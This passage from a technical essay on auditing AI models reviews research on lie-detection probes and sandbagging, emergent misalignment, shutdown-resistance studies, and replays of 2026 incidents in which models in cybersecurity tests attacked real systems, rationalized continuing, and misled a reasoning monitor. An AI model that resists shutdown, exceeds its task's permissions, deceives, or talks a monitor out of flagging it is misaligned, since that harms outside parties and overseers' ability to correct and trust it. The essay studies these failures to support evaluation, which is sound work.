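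Ying and colleagues then built two sets of lies. For *sycophantic lying*, they first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics to get its own answers. They then asked each question again after an introduction from an expert, such as someone with a mathematics PhD from Berkeley, who named a different answer. If the model switched, they counted the new answer as a lie. The matching honest case used the same question and expert, but the expert named the model's original answer. The model switched on 8.5% of questions.

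For *expectation-inverted lying*, the model was told to pretend to be a dishonest person. Since the user then expected false statements, the true ones were counted as lies.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did little better than chance on both sets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on the inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below the chance level of 0.5.

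Neither result is clearly a failure to detect dishonesty. Under the formula for honesty given earlier, a true statement is not a lie, whatever the user expected. With the inverted labels, a perfect detector of literal falsehood would score 0, and a perfect detector of defied expectations would score 1. The probes scored 0.55, so they detected neither reliably.

When a model changes its answer to agree with a professor, it may be lying sycophantically, or the professor may have persuaded it. The professor's opinion is both evidence and pressure, so removing it to learn what the model "really" thinks removes both. If the professor persuaded the model, there is no lie to find, and a good honesty probe should score about 0.5. Ying and colleagues kept only questions on which the model was initially confident, and they got much the same result when they kept only those it had first answered correctly.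 This makes persuasion less likely but doesn't rule it out. One could test for persuasion by asking the model, after it switches, to write the answer key for an exam. If it went back to its first answer, the switch was probably a lie.

#### Training on every kind at once

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of truth and lying together, and it did well on every kind, about as well as the best probe for each. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on only one kind doesn't find it.

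The same pattern could arise even if the two kinds of lie have nothing in common inside the model. Suppose factual falsehoods raise one number in the activations, $x$, and sycophantic lies raise a different number, $y$. A probe trained only on factual falsehoods reads $x$ and does no better than chance on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on both reads $x + y$ and catches both, but it would miss a third kind of lie that raises only $z$. Ying and colleagues raise a similar possibility, warning that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector. Training a probe on every kind of lie but one, then testing it on the one left out, would distinguish the two explanations.

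They also found a measure that predicts almost perfectly which probes transfer. For two probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations, it is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The cosine between the probes' directions, weighted by how much activations vary along each dimension, accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. The ordinary cosine is misleading because it counts all 8,192 dimensions equally, though activations hardly vary along most of them. For example, if activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the directions $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ have a weighted cosine of 0.998, because activations barely vary along the axis where the directions differ. Their ordinary cosine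 is −0.8, which wrongly suggests that the probes give very different scores.

The weighted cosine is algebraically equal to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. So the finding is that a probe works on a new kind of lie to the extent that it scores the examples as a probe trained on that kind would. This correlation helps explain a failure afterwards, but it can't predict one for a kind of lie nobody has labelled yet, because calculating it requires a probe trained on that kind.

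#### Base models, chat models and steering

Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth (all but the ethical) detected sycophancy better in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in the chat models made from them. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 for the 70B chat model and 0.59 for the 8B. In the Qwen models, the gap appeared only under a stricter setting that keeps the probe's weights small. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training separates sycophantic lying from other falsehoods inside the model, and that this may be why chat models flatter users more. The comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but showing that the separation causes the flattery would require undoing it and checking whether the model became less sycophantic.

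They did run an experiment on cause in Llama 8B, using 1,024 factual questions, each paired with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type. They steered the model along each direction and measured the change in

$$\log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

Steering along directions specific to one domain made the correct answer about 5% more likely, on average, relative to the wrong one, while steering along the general direction made it about 7% less likely. Steering along the sycophancy direction reduced it even more. These effects are small, and a test of factual recall favors directions that came from factual statements. Still, the direction that best detected falsehoods across domains did not make the model more accurate, which is a reason to doubt that the model relies on it when answering.

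### When truth and the expected answer share a label

Telling a model to deceive can change what a truth probe picks up. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) had two models judge statements as "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, the probes followed the answer the model had been told to give instead of the facts. Jayabahu shows that the choice of training labels can produce the same result, so the result does not by itself show that a deceiving model hides the truth or stops representing it.

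In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then says they are an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Training data from the ally trials can't determine whether a truth probe measures the secret bit or the answer the task calls for. The two have the same label on those trials, so training a probe for either is the same calculation on the same data and produces the same probe. Most people would train on these trials because the model is expected to be truthful there.

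On rival trials the labels are opposites. Let $s$ be the probe's score, $x_1$ a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and $x_0$ one where it is 0. As a detector of the bit, the probe should score $x_1$ higher, and as a detector of the expected answer it should score $x_0$ higher:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{bit}} = P\big(s(x_1) > s(x_0)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x_1) = s(x_0)\big)$$

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = P\big(s(x_0) > s(x_1)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x_1) = s(x_0)\big)$$

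When the expected answer is always the opposite of the bit, the AUROCs for the two labels sum to 1, because swapping the labels turns every win in a pairwise comparison into a loss and leaves ties as ties. Suppose two trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with bit 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The trial with bit 1 scores higher in only one of the four comparisons (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC is 0.25 for the bit and 0.75 for the expected answer. A truth probe whose AUROC falls to 0.25 therefore detects the expected answer with an AUROC of 0.75.

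#### What happened when rival trials joined the training data

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial tested. Each prompt assigned new letters to 0 and 1 to keep the probe from just detecting which symbol the model was about to write. At the last layer, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals over three training runs. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the bit was still readable.

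Jayabahu describes the comparison's limits. The second probe had roughly 700 training examples instead of 350, and they included labelled lies, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying would not have. No experiment gave the two probes equal amounts of data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading information copied from the prompt rather than anything the model worked out.

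To address the copying problem, a second task made the model infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma, a probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. A bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4, so the delay is evidence against simple copying. But this model was instructed to deceive, with no reward training, and it lied to rivals only some of the time. Three attempts to train a model to lie reliably on this task failed. Consistent lying and a perfectly readable truth have therefore appeared together only where the prompt states the truth.

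Shared labels can produce a reversed score, but they don't always. Two of Jayabahu's models learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was. The ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on those models' rival trials, so the probes tracked the bit in those cases.

Retraining the probe for each condition can cause a similar confusion. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. When a new probe was trained on allies for each wording, the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which made it look as if some wordings had reversed how the model represents truth. A single probe trained under one wording and applied to the other fourteen scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Under the wording with the largest gap, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both were perfectly accurate on allies, so their accuracy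 on truthful cases could not have distinguished them.

These probes read the bit, and detecting a lie still requires comparing it with what the model said. Honesty depends on that comparison, so these probes are closer to that property than a probe for "deception" is.

### One honesty signal or many

A single probe could catch every lie only if different lies had something in common inside the model. Natarajan and colleagues argue for a separate probe for each threat. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the other three for no more than 3% each. They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, concealment and overt lying, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

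| Choice of instruction pair | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The standard pair | 0.689 |
| The best single pair for all datasets | 0.721 |
| The best pair for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper bound, because they chose each pair by its score on the same dataset they were testing. When they chose a probe on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other, it ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated test sets whose type of deception was known in advance. The probe matching that type beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. Knowing the type of deception therefore helps, but the types overlap a great deal.

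Results on the MASK dataset show why the instructions matter so much. On questions where the model knows the facts, the standard probe scored 0.374, well below chance. In one case, the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asked whether the company had known about software problems before two crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues think the probe may be reacting to the model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie. That would be the confusion between truth and the expected answer that Jayabahu described, in a more realistic setting, though Jayabahu does not claim to have explained this result.

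Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, argues that the signal of lying is at least partly universal across models. Because different models' activations are not directly comparable, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. A probe trained on one family of models then detected lies in two others with an average AUROC of 0.933. The average was still 0.821 when the kind of lie also changed, from role-play to a bluffing game. But the models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and they lied because the prompt told them to or because a game required it. When Nyoma made the honest prompts as long as the dishonest ones, transfer to and from one of the three families collapsed. The shared signal may well indicate that the prompt asks for a falsehood, in which case it would be absent when a model lies without being told or required to.

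The number of directions that encode deception does not establish how many kinds of deception a model represents, because a network can store the same information many times over. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, repeatedly found a direction that encoded deception, removed it and looked for another. They found about 20 in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Ying and colleagues used a similar procedure in two stages. The first five directions from joint training each worked across all their domains. After removing the shared directions, they could still find others that worked on one domain and performed close to chance elsewhere, so both general and domain-specific information were present.

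#### Characters who lie and questions nobody can answer

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried instead to find a general direction without using labelled lies. They had a model play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They then averaged the activations for each character and found the main directions along which the characters differed. Probes restricted to the top three directions transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes on the full activations. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, with good transfer within each and poor transfer between them, so even the label "sycophancy" may cover more than one property.

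Al Zami and colleagues extended the method to Llama 3.3 70B and added characters who deny knowing things they know. The resulting direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 when applied across datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It also did better than such probes on Mistral and Gemma, but worse on Qwen.

On lies about knowledge, however, the persona directions mostly followed the wording. The one built only from the new characters flagged 88% of the lies, nearly all of which were false denials, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials. To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues looked only at replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer." On these, the persona directions scored at most 0.721, which is below the upper end (0.733) of the range containing 95% of random directions. The lies and the honest denials answered different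 questions, so they differed in topic as well as in honesty, and even a random direction could pick up some of that difference.

A second direction, the *knowledge direction*, was built from knowledge alone, by comparing 60 questions the model can answer with 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. Every question was followed by the same scripted denial. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies, above the range for random directions. It also beat that range on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. A direction that follows knowledge should help detect false denials of knowledge, but there is no reason to expect it to catch a false claim about, say, whether a file was deleted.

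When Al Zami and colleagues set the cutoff to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies on any model.

The results favor several overlapping signals of lying over a single one. Probes transfer between many kinds of lie, but nobody has yet shown a single signal that reliably detects kinds left out of training. An auditor who requires honesty should therefore list the kinds of lie that the requirement covers and test the probe on each, since a good average score can hide a kind that the probe misses completely.

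### What a score allows one to conclude

A high AUROC shows that something in the activations separates cases with different labels, but not that it is the property the labels are named after. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested probes meant to detect whether a model's answer is correct. Lu had four models answer mathematics and film questions, then asked each model whether its own answer was right. These judgments were usually correct, so the informative cases were the wrong answers that a model endorsed and the right answers that it rejected.

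A correctness probe should give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. Lu derived directions from correctness labels alone in one subject and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the directions tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected (AUROC 0.567 to 0.874 for this reversed order). The probes tracked the model's opinion of its answer, which is partly useful for studying honesty rather than accuracy. But Lu notes that the signal might instead reflect commitment to an answer already given. A high test score supports a claim about honesty only if the test included cases where alternative explanations like this one predict a different result.

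A score near 0.5 shows that this probe does not rank these cases usefully, but the information may still be present. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.606 on *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms. A probe trained on sandbagging itself scored 0.869, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. A probe trained only on role-play could do nearly as well when restricted to about 14 of these directions, but the researchers needed labelled examples of sandbagging to choose the 14. When a language model instead chose directions from descriptions of what they seemed to encode, without sandbagging labels, the score rose only to 0.662.

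A score near 0.5 can also come from two opposite effects that cancel out, with half the lies scoring above the honest answers and half below. The labels may also be wrong, as they would be if the experts had persuaded Ying and colleagues' model. Before concluding that a model does not represent its own dishonesty, one should at least train a probe on the same kind of lie. If that probe also fails, the result shows only that a probe of that type, trained on that amount of data, could not detect the dishonesty.

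An AUROC clearly below 0.5 is more informative than one at 0.5, because it means the probe's score is related to the label in the opposite direction from the one expected. This reversal is not evidence that the model is hiding anything, since it also occurs when nobody is lying. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on the negated sentences was close to 0. The early layers mostly carried a signal that reversed when a sentence contained "not". By the middle layers, probes trained on the same sentences handled both forms.

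The layer mattered just as much for the false denials of knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues' instruction-trained probe scored 0.109 on them at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Reversing the layer-20 probe would raise 0.109 to 0.891, but it would also reverse the scores on the kinds of lie the probe had ranked correctly. It is safer to add labelled examples of the failing kind to the training data and test again on new ones. If the score recovers, the layer-20 activations already contained the information, and the original labels were not enough to find it.

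## Starting from something a model was seen to do

The probes in the previous section depend on labels, so investigators can use them to search only for kinds of dishonesty that somebody thought to label. An investigator can instead start from an observed failure, sometimes one that nobody had imagined, and work backward to its cause.

### From an episode to a cause

The auditor in the first section had a complaint about one rejected applicant, whose résumé showed an eighteen-month gap in employment. Going from such a complaint to an explanation takes five steps. The numbers in this example are invented.

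1. *Reproduce the behavior.* The auditor runs the same prompt 100 times, and the model rejects the applicant 90 times. Every later comparison uses this rate as its baseline.
2. *Find the smallest change that removes it.* Swapping the name leaves the rate at 90%. Filling the gap with a job lowers it to 10%.
3. *List rival explanations.* The model may penalize the gap, or it may count total years of work, which the added job also increased. Starting the applicant's first job eighteen months earlier separates the two, because it adds experience but leaves the gap.
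4. *Locate the cause.* Activation patching between the accepted and rejected versions shows which parts change the answer.
5. *Test the explanation on new cases.* If the gap is the cause, other applicants with gaps should be rejected more often, and filling their gaps should help them too.

Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a model rejects anyone who has an employment gap or lacks a degree, and an applicant has both problems. Fixing either one alone doesn't change the decision, so an auditor may wrongly conclude that neither matters. The auditor would have to fix both at once to see their effect.

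The best-known early circuit was found this way. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from the observation that GPT-2 Small correctly completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They compared these sentences with versions containing three different names, which have no repeated name to indicate the answer, and traced the behavior to 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others direct attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. When they ablated the other heads, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

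The explanation also predicted that the model would fail if the text mentioned Mary a second time, because repetition would no longer single out John. With an added sentence about Mary, the model preferred the wrong name in about 23% of cases, up from under 1%.

### Narrow training that spread

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans.

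The effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code in the training data but had the user ask for it and explain that it was for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the problem, and deceiving the user seems to have mattered. Training on secure code did not cause it either, which counts against the idea that any fine-tuning on code weakens a model's safety training.

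OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked inside the model for the cause of emergent misalignment. OpenAI's researchers first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance produced the effect, as training on code had. They then ran the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and used a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4o to list the features whose activity had risen most. Finally, they steered the model with the features at the top of the list to test whether those features caused the misalignment.

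The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responds most in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer. This supports the explanation that the training had taught the model to play a certain kind of character, and that writing flawed code was only one part of that role.

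The feature's activity separated the misaligned models from the others. In some mixtures of good and bad training data, it rose when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the behavioral test found no misaligned answers. A developer who saw this rise could act early. A few hundred good examples were enough to realign a misaligned model.

That is an advantage over testing outputs alone, but to find the feature, the researchers needed models that had already failed. The feature also detects only one route to bad behavior. A model that harms people to finish a task, without playing a villain, might not activate it at all.

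### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research gave models simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they continued. Some models disabled the shutdown script and went on to the next problem. This looked like self-preservation, but a model might also disable the script just to finish the problems.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown. The researchers concluded from the model's written reasoning that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance vanished. The same clarification worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Although the work came from an interpretability team, it relied on the written reasoning and the edited prompts and did not search the activations.

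The result makes a strong drive for self-preservation unlikely in that setting. It does not rule out a weak one, because a model with a mild preference for staying on might still obey a clear order. Separating the explanations requires changing what the shutdown would stop, while keeping the instructions the same:

| | The task is unfinished | The task is finished |
|---|---|---|
| **Shutdown stops the model** | Both explanations predict resistance | Only self-preservation predicts resistance |
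| **Shutdown stops another program that the task needs** | Only the wish to finish predicts resistance | Neither predicts resistance |

The original experiment covers only the top left cell, where the explanations agree.

The explanation also doesn't fit every model and wording. Palisade tried increasingly firm instructions, ending with one that put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the script. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, some of which resisted in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a developer would normally put it, than in the user's message.

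The requirement determines whether the behavior counts as a violation despite the ambiguous prompt. If the requirement is that the model never interferes with shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro violated it, and the unclear prompt explains why. Google DeepMind found no violation of a narrower requirement that covers only prompts giving shutdown priority. The narrower requirement is easier to meet, but it makes safety depend on every operator remembering to write that shutdown takes priority.

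### Replaying the incidents of 2026

In 2026, models taking cybersecurity tests entered real systems unrelated to the tests. Anthropic's four cases, mentioned in the section on invariance, happened because a configuration error left the models connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their prompts that they had no access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found other cases in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

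In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated its cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic revised this explanation and said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements. By then, its researchers had replayed the incidents by cutting a transcript at a chosen action, editing what the model had just read, and letting the model continue many times while another model simulated the outside world.

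#### What moved Mythos 5

If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, better evidence that the systems were real should have changed its actions. If it was indifferent, the evidence might have changed what it said but not its actions. If its wish to finish the task was distorting its judgment, it should have judged the same evidence differently outside the task.

When researchers added signs of a real system at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without these signs, which is strong evidence against an honest mistake. But the model wasn't wholly indifferent to whether the target was real. When the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet, it never continued by its original route, although in 22%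 of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized evidence as real in only 1% of its actions, called the environment simulated in 72%, and not addressed whether it was real in the rest. This gap probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. They also had not read the prompt saying that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. Giving them the original instructions with each piece of evidence would be a fairer test.

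The model's answers to questions support the same conclusion. When it admitted a small chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that its answer was a private note (27% compared with 13%).

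The effect of a reminder to stay within the task also depended on its timing. The reminder stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, 55% when one turn of the model's own work followed it, and 40% when three turns did. Anthropic suspects that the model's own momentum helped bias its reading of the evidence.

#### The same failure with different causes

The other two incidents that Anthropic replayed looked similar from the outside, but different changes stopped them. Anthropic had not released the internal research model in the table.

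| Model | Change to the transcript | Went ahead before | Went ahead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the system is real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host is live | About 45% | 0% by the original route |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 69% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access is not permitted | 69% | 23%, nearly all only reading |
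| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
| Internal research model | Reasoning begins by saying the target is real, instead of with a neutral opening | 86% | 0% |

When asked, Opus 4.7 already identified the company as real 89% of the time, but it also answered 75% of the time that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference, while evidence about permission did.

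The internal research model had lost its assigned target when the test environment shut the machine down. When Anthropic replayed that moment with instructions that let the model end a broken task without penalty, it quit within four turns every time. Having no acceptable way to stop seems to have been part of the cause. The incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 fits this explanation, though Anthropic has studied it less closely. That model tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command didn't work.

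#### AISI's replays

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the most serious of AISI's runs. When the full record of a long run no longer fits in the model's context window, the run continues from an automatic summary. The summary in this run had used words like "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, which could itself have misled the model, so the researchers first replaced them with neutral wording. They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications indicating that the person affected was real and unconnected with the test, running each model 25 times at each of nine numbers of clarifications.

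Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs even with 16 clarifications. Ignorance can't explain this, because after about four clarifications the model usually answered correctly when given the same information and asked separately whether continuing would harm a real person and fall outside the task. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

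Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would cause harm. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the person was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The position of the added text may explain much of the apparent conflict between these replays and Anthropic's, in which one line was enough to stop Mythos 5. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, whereas AISI put its clarifications inside a long summary, from which the model could then work for up to 50 turns. This could matter because a reminder lost much of its effect after just one turn. Moving AISI's clarifications into the latest message would test this explanation.

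Järviniemi and colleagues call the behavior "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the person was real. One was that the person's project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers commonly have such files. Every invalid argument they saw favored the answer "simulated". This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it may seem, because the person was real, and arguing for the true answer is less likely to require an invalid argument. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

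Replays can show which facts change an action without showing how training made the model act that way. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Milder forms of this reasoning occurred during Mythos 5's training but did not become more common over time.

### How much the internal evidence added

Anthropic examined the models' activations using natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into a written description, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions, but at 44 of them (19%) the written description indicated that it was real. Words of doubt such as "probably" were active at slightly more positions when the model called the environment simulated (11.6%) than in matched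 text (8.2%).

Anthropic rightly treats these results as weak. The autoencoders can produce false descriptions, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often they describe a simulated system as real. They also described 4% of Mythos 5's reassuring answers as rationalizations, for example as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the description might only summarize the text.

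A comparison in the internal research model has a similar weakness. When asked what it would do if it knew the target was real, the model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed. In 210 of those 225, it carried on anyway, and 10 of the 210 showed a stable sign of rationalization. Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But if the comparison relied mainly on the 15 remaining answers, the same rate would produce fewer than one sign among them on average, so finding none is weak evidence of a difference.

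Most of the evidence about motive comes from the edited replays. Järviniemi and colleagues relied on behavior, written reasoning and answers to questions, as Google DeepMind had in the shutdown case. Researchers found an internal feature they could use to both change and detect the behavior in only one of the three safety cases, emergent misalignment.

Written reasoning is still not a safe substitute. One of Anthropic's monitors read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions and flagged about 1% of the actions. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The model's explanation had led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at risk. An investigator who relies on the same explanation could make the same mistake, as Anthropic did in July.

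### What a real failure provides

An incident shows from the start that the failure can happen. Nobody has to argue that the situation was realistic, as they do for the honeypots in the section on invariance, where signs of a test may have changed the model's behavior.

Starting from an observed behavior can also reveal a requirement that nobody had written down. Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its limits. It has since added such exercises to its pre-release tests. Similarly, few people before 2025 would have thought to require that a model's opinions about humanity stay the same after it is trained to write flawed code, though the requirement seems obvious now that the failure is known.

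The wording of the new requirement should come from the replays. One rule that covers both Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 is that the model takes no harmful action against a system unless its instructions allow it, whether or not it thinks the system is real. After the July explanation, it would have been reasonable to require only that the model not attack systems it believes are real. Opus 4.7 broke that rule, but Mythos 5 might have kept it if it really believed its targets were simulations.

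### What the explanation leaves out

A search that starts from an incident can't begin until one has happened and somebody has noticed it. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. A second scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, but it began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed any failure that left no such sign.

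The replays also cover a narrow range of conditions. They begin partway through a run, after the model has taken questionable steps, so they may partly measure a tendency to continue a course of action that is already under way. When researchers replay a transcript with a different model, that model starts from decisions it might never have made.

The biggest risk is assuming that an explanation of one episode covers the whole property. Claude Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time at the decision point in Mythos 5's transcript, but it almost always went ahead at the decision point in the internal research model's transcript. A developer who had studied only the Mythos 5 incident would have thought the problem was fixed in Opus 5, the newer model.

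One model can also break different requirements in different episodes. In the September assessment, Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. But in October, Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty by Mythos 5 in the AISI test, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. A repair that made the model respect the limits of its task might not fix the dishonesty, which could reappear in work unrelated to security.

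### Turning a replay into a property test

A replay that changes one fact produces an input pair, and with it an investigator can test a requirement instead of just explaining an event. Let $x$ be a situation in which a model could act against some system, and let $X$ be all the situations that the requirement covers. The rule about permission becomes

$$\forall x \in X \text{ in which the instructions do not allow the action}:\quad P(\text{harmful action} \mid x) \le \varepsilon$$

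where $\varepsilon$ is the highest rate that whoever sets the requirement will tolerate.

The replays should vary whether the instructions allow the action, forbid it or don't mention it. Opus 4.7 never went ahead when the operator's note forbade access, so it met the requirement in those replays. With the original prompt, which didn't say which systems were part of the exercise, it went ahead 69% of the time, sometimes only to read. Testing only explicit prohibitions would have missed this case, which caused the incident.

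The difference in a model's behavior between two versions of a test can help find a cause, but it doesn't show whether the model meets the requirement. Mythos 5 went ahead about equally often with and without extra evidence that the situation was real, so the difference was close to zero. A model that refused in both versions would also show a difference of zero, and it would be safe. The test therefore has to report the rate for each version separately.

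So far this tests only one transcript, so the next step is to keep the fact and change everything around it. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, each with a stated target, and recorded how often a model at least tried to complete an attack on an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
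| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

This has become an ordinary test of a property, which developers can run before anything goes wrong. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI used it on that model before release. But the test lacks the main advantage of an incident, which is that the situation was real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The newer Claude models suspected a test of their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models' low rates of misbehavior may therefore reflect better recognition of tests as well as better conduct.

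The two zeros in the table should also be interpreted differently. According to their reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because going further would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's zero might therefore not hold if those obstacles were removed. One more replay, with only the obstacle removed, could test this by counting how often GPT-5.5 goes on.

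## Checking that the model uses the mechanism that was found

Whether an auditor starts from a requirement or a complaint, the search ends with a proposed mechanism, for example that one attention head infers gender from the name and raises the score. That proposal could be wrong. Another mechanism might fit the results just as well, the model might hold the information without using it, or the experiment might have created an effect that never occurs in normal use.

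### Many explanations can fit perfectly

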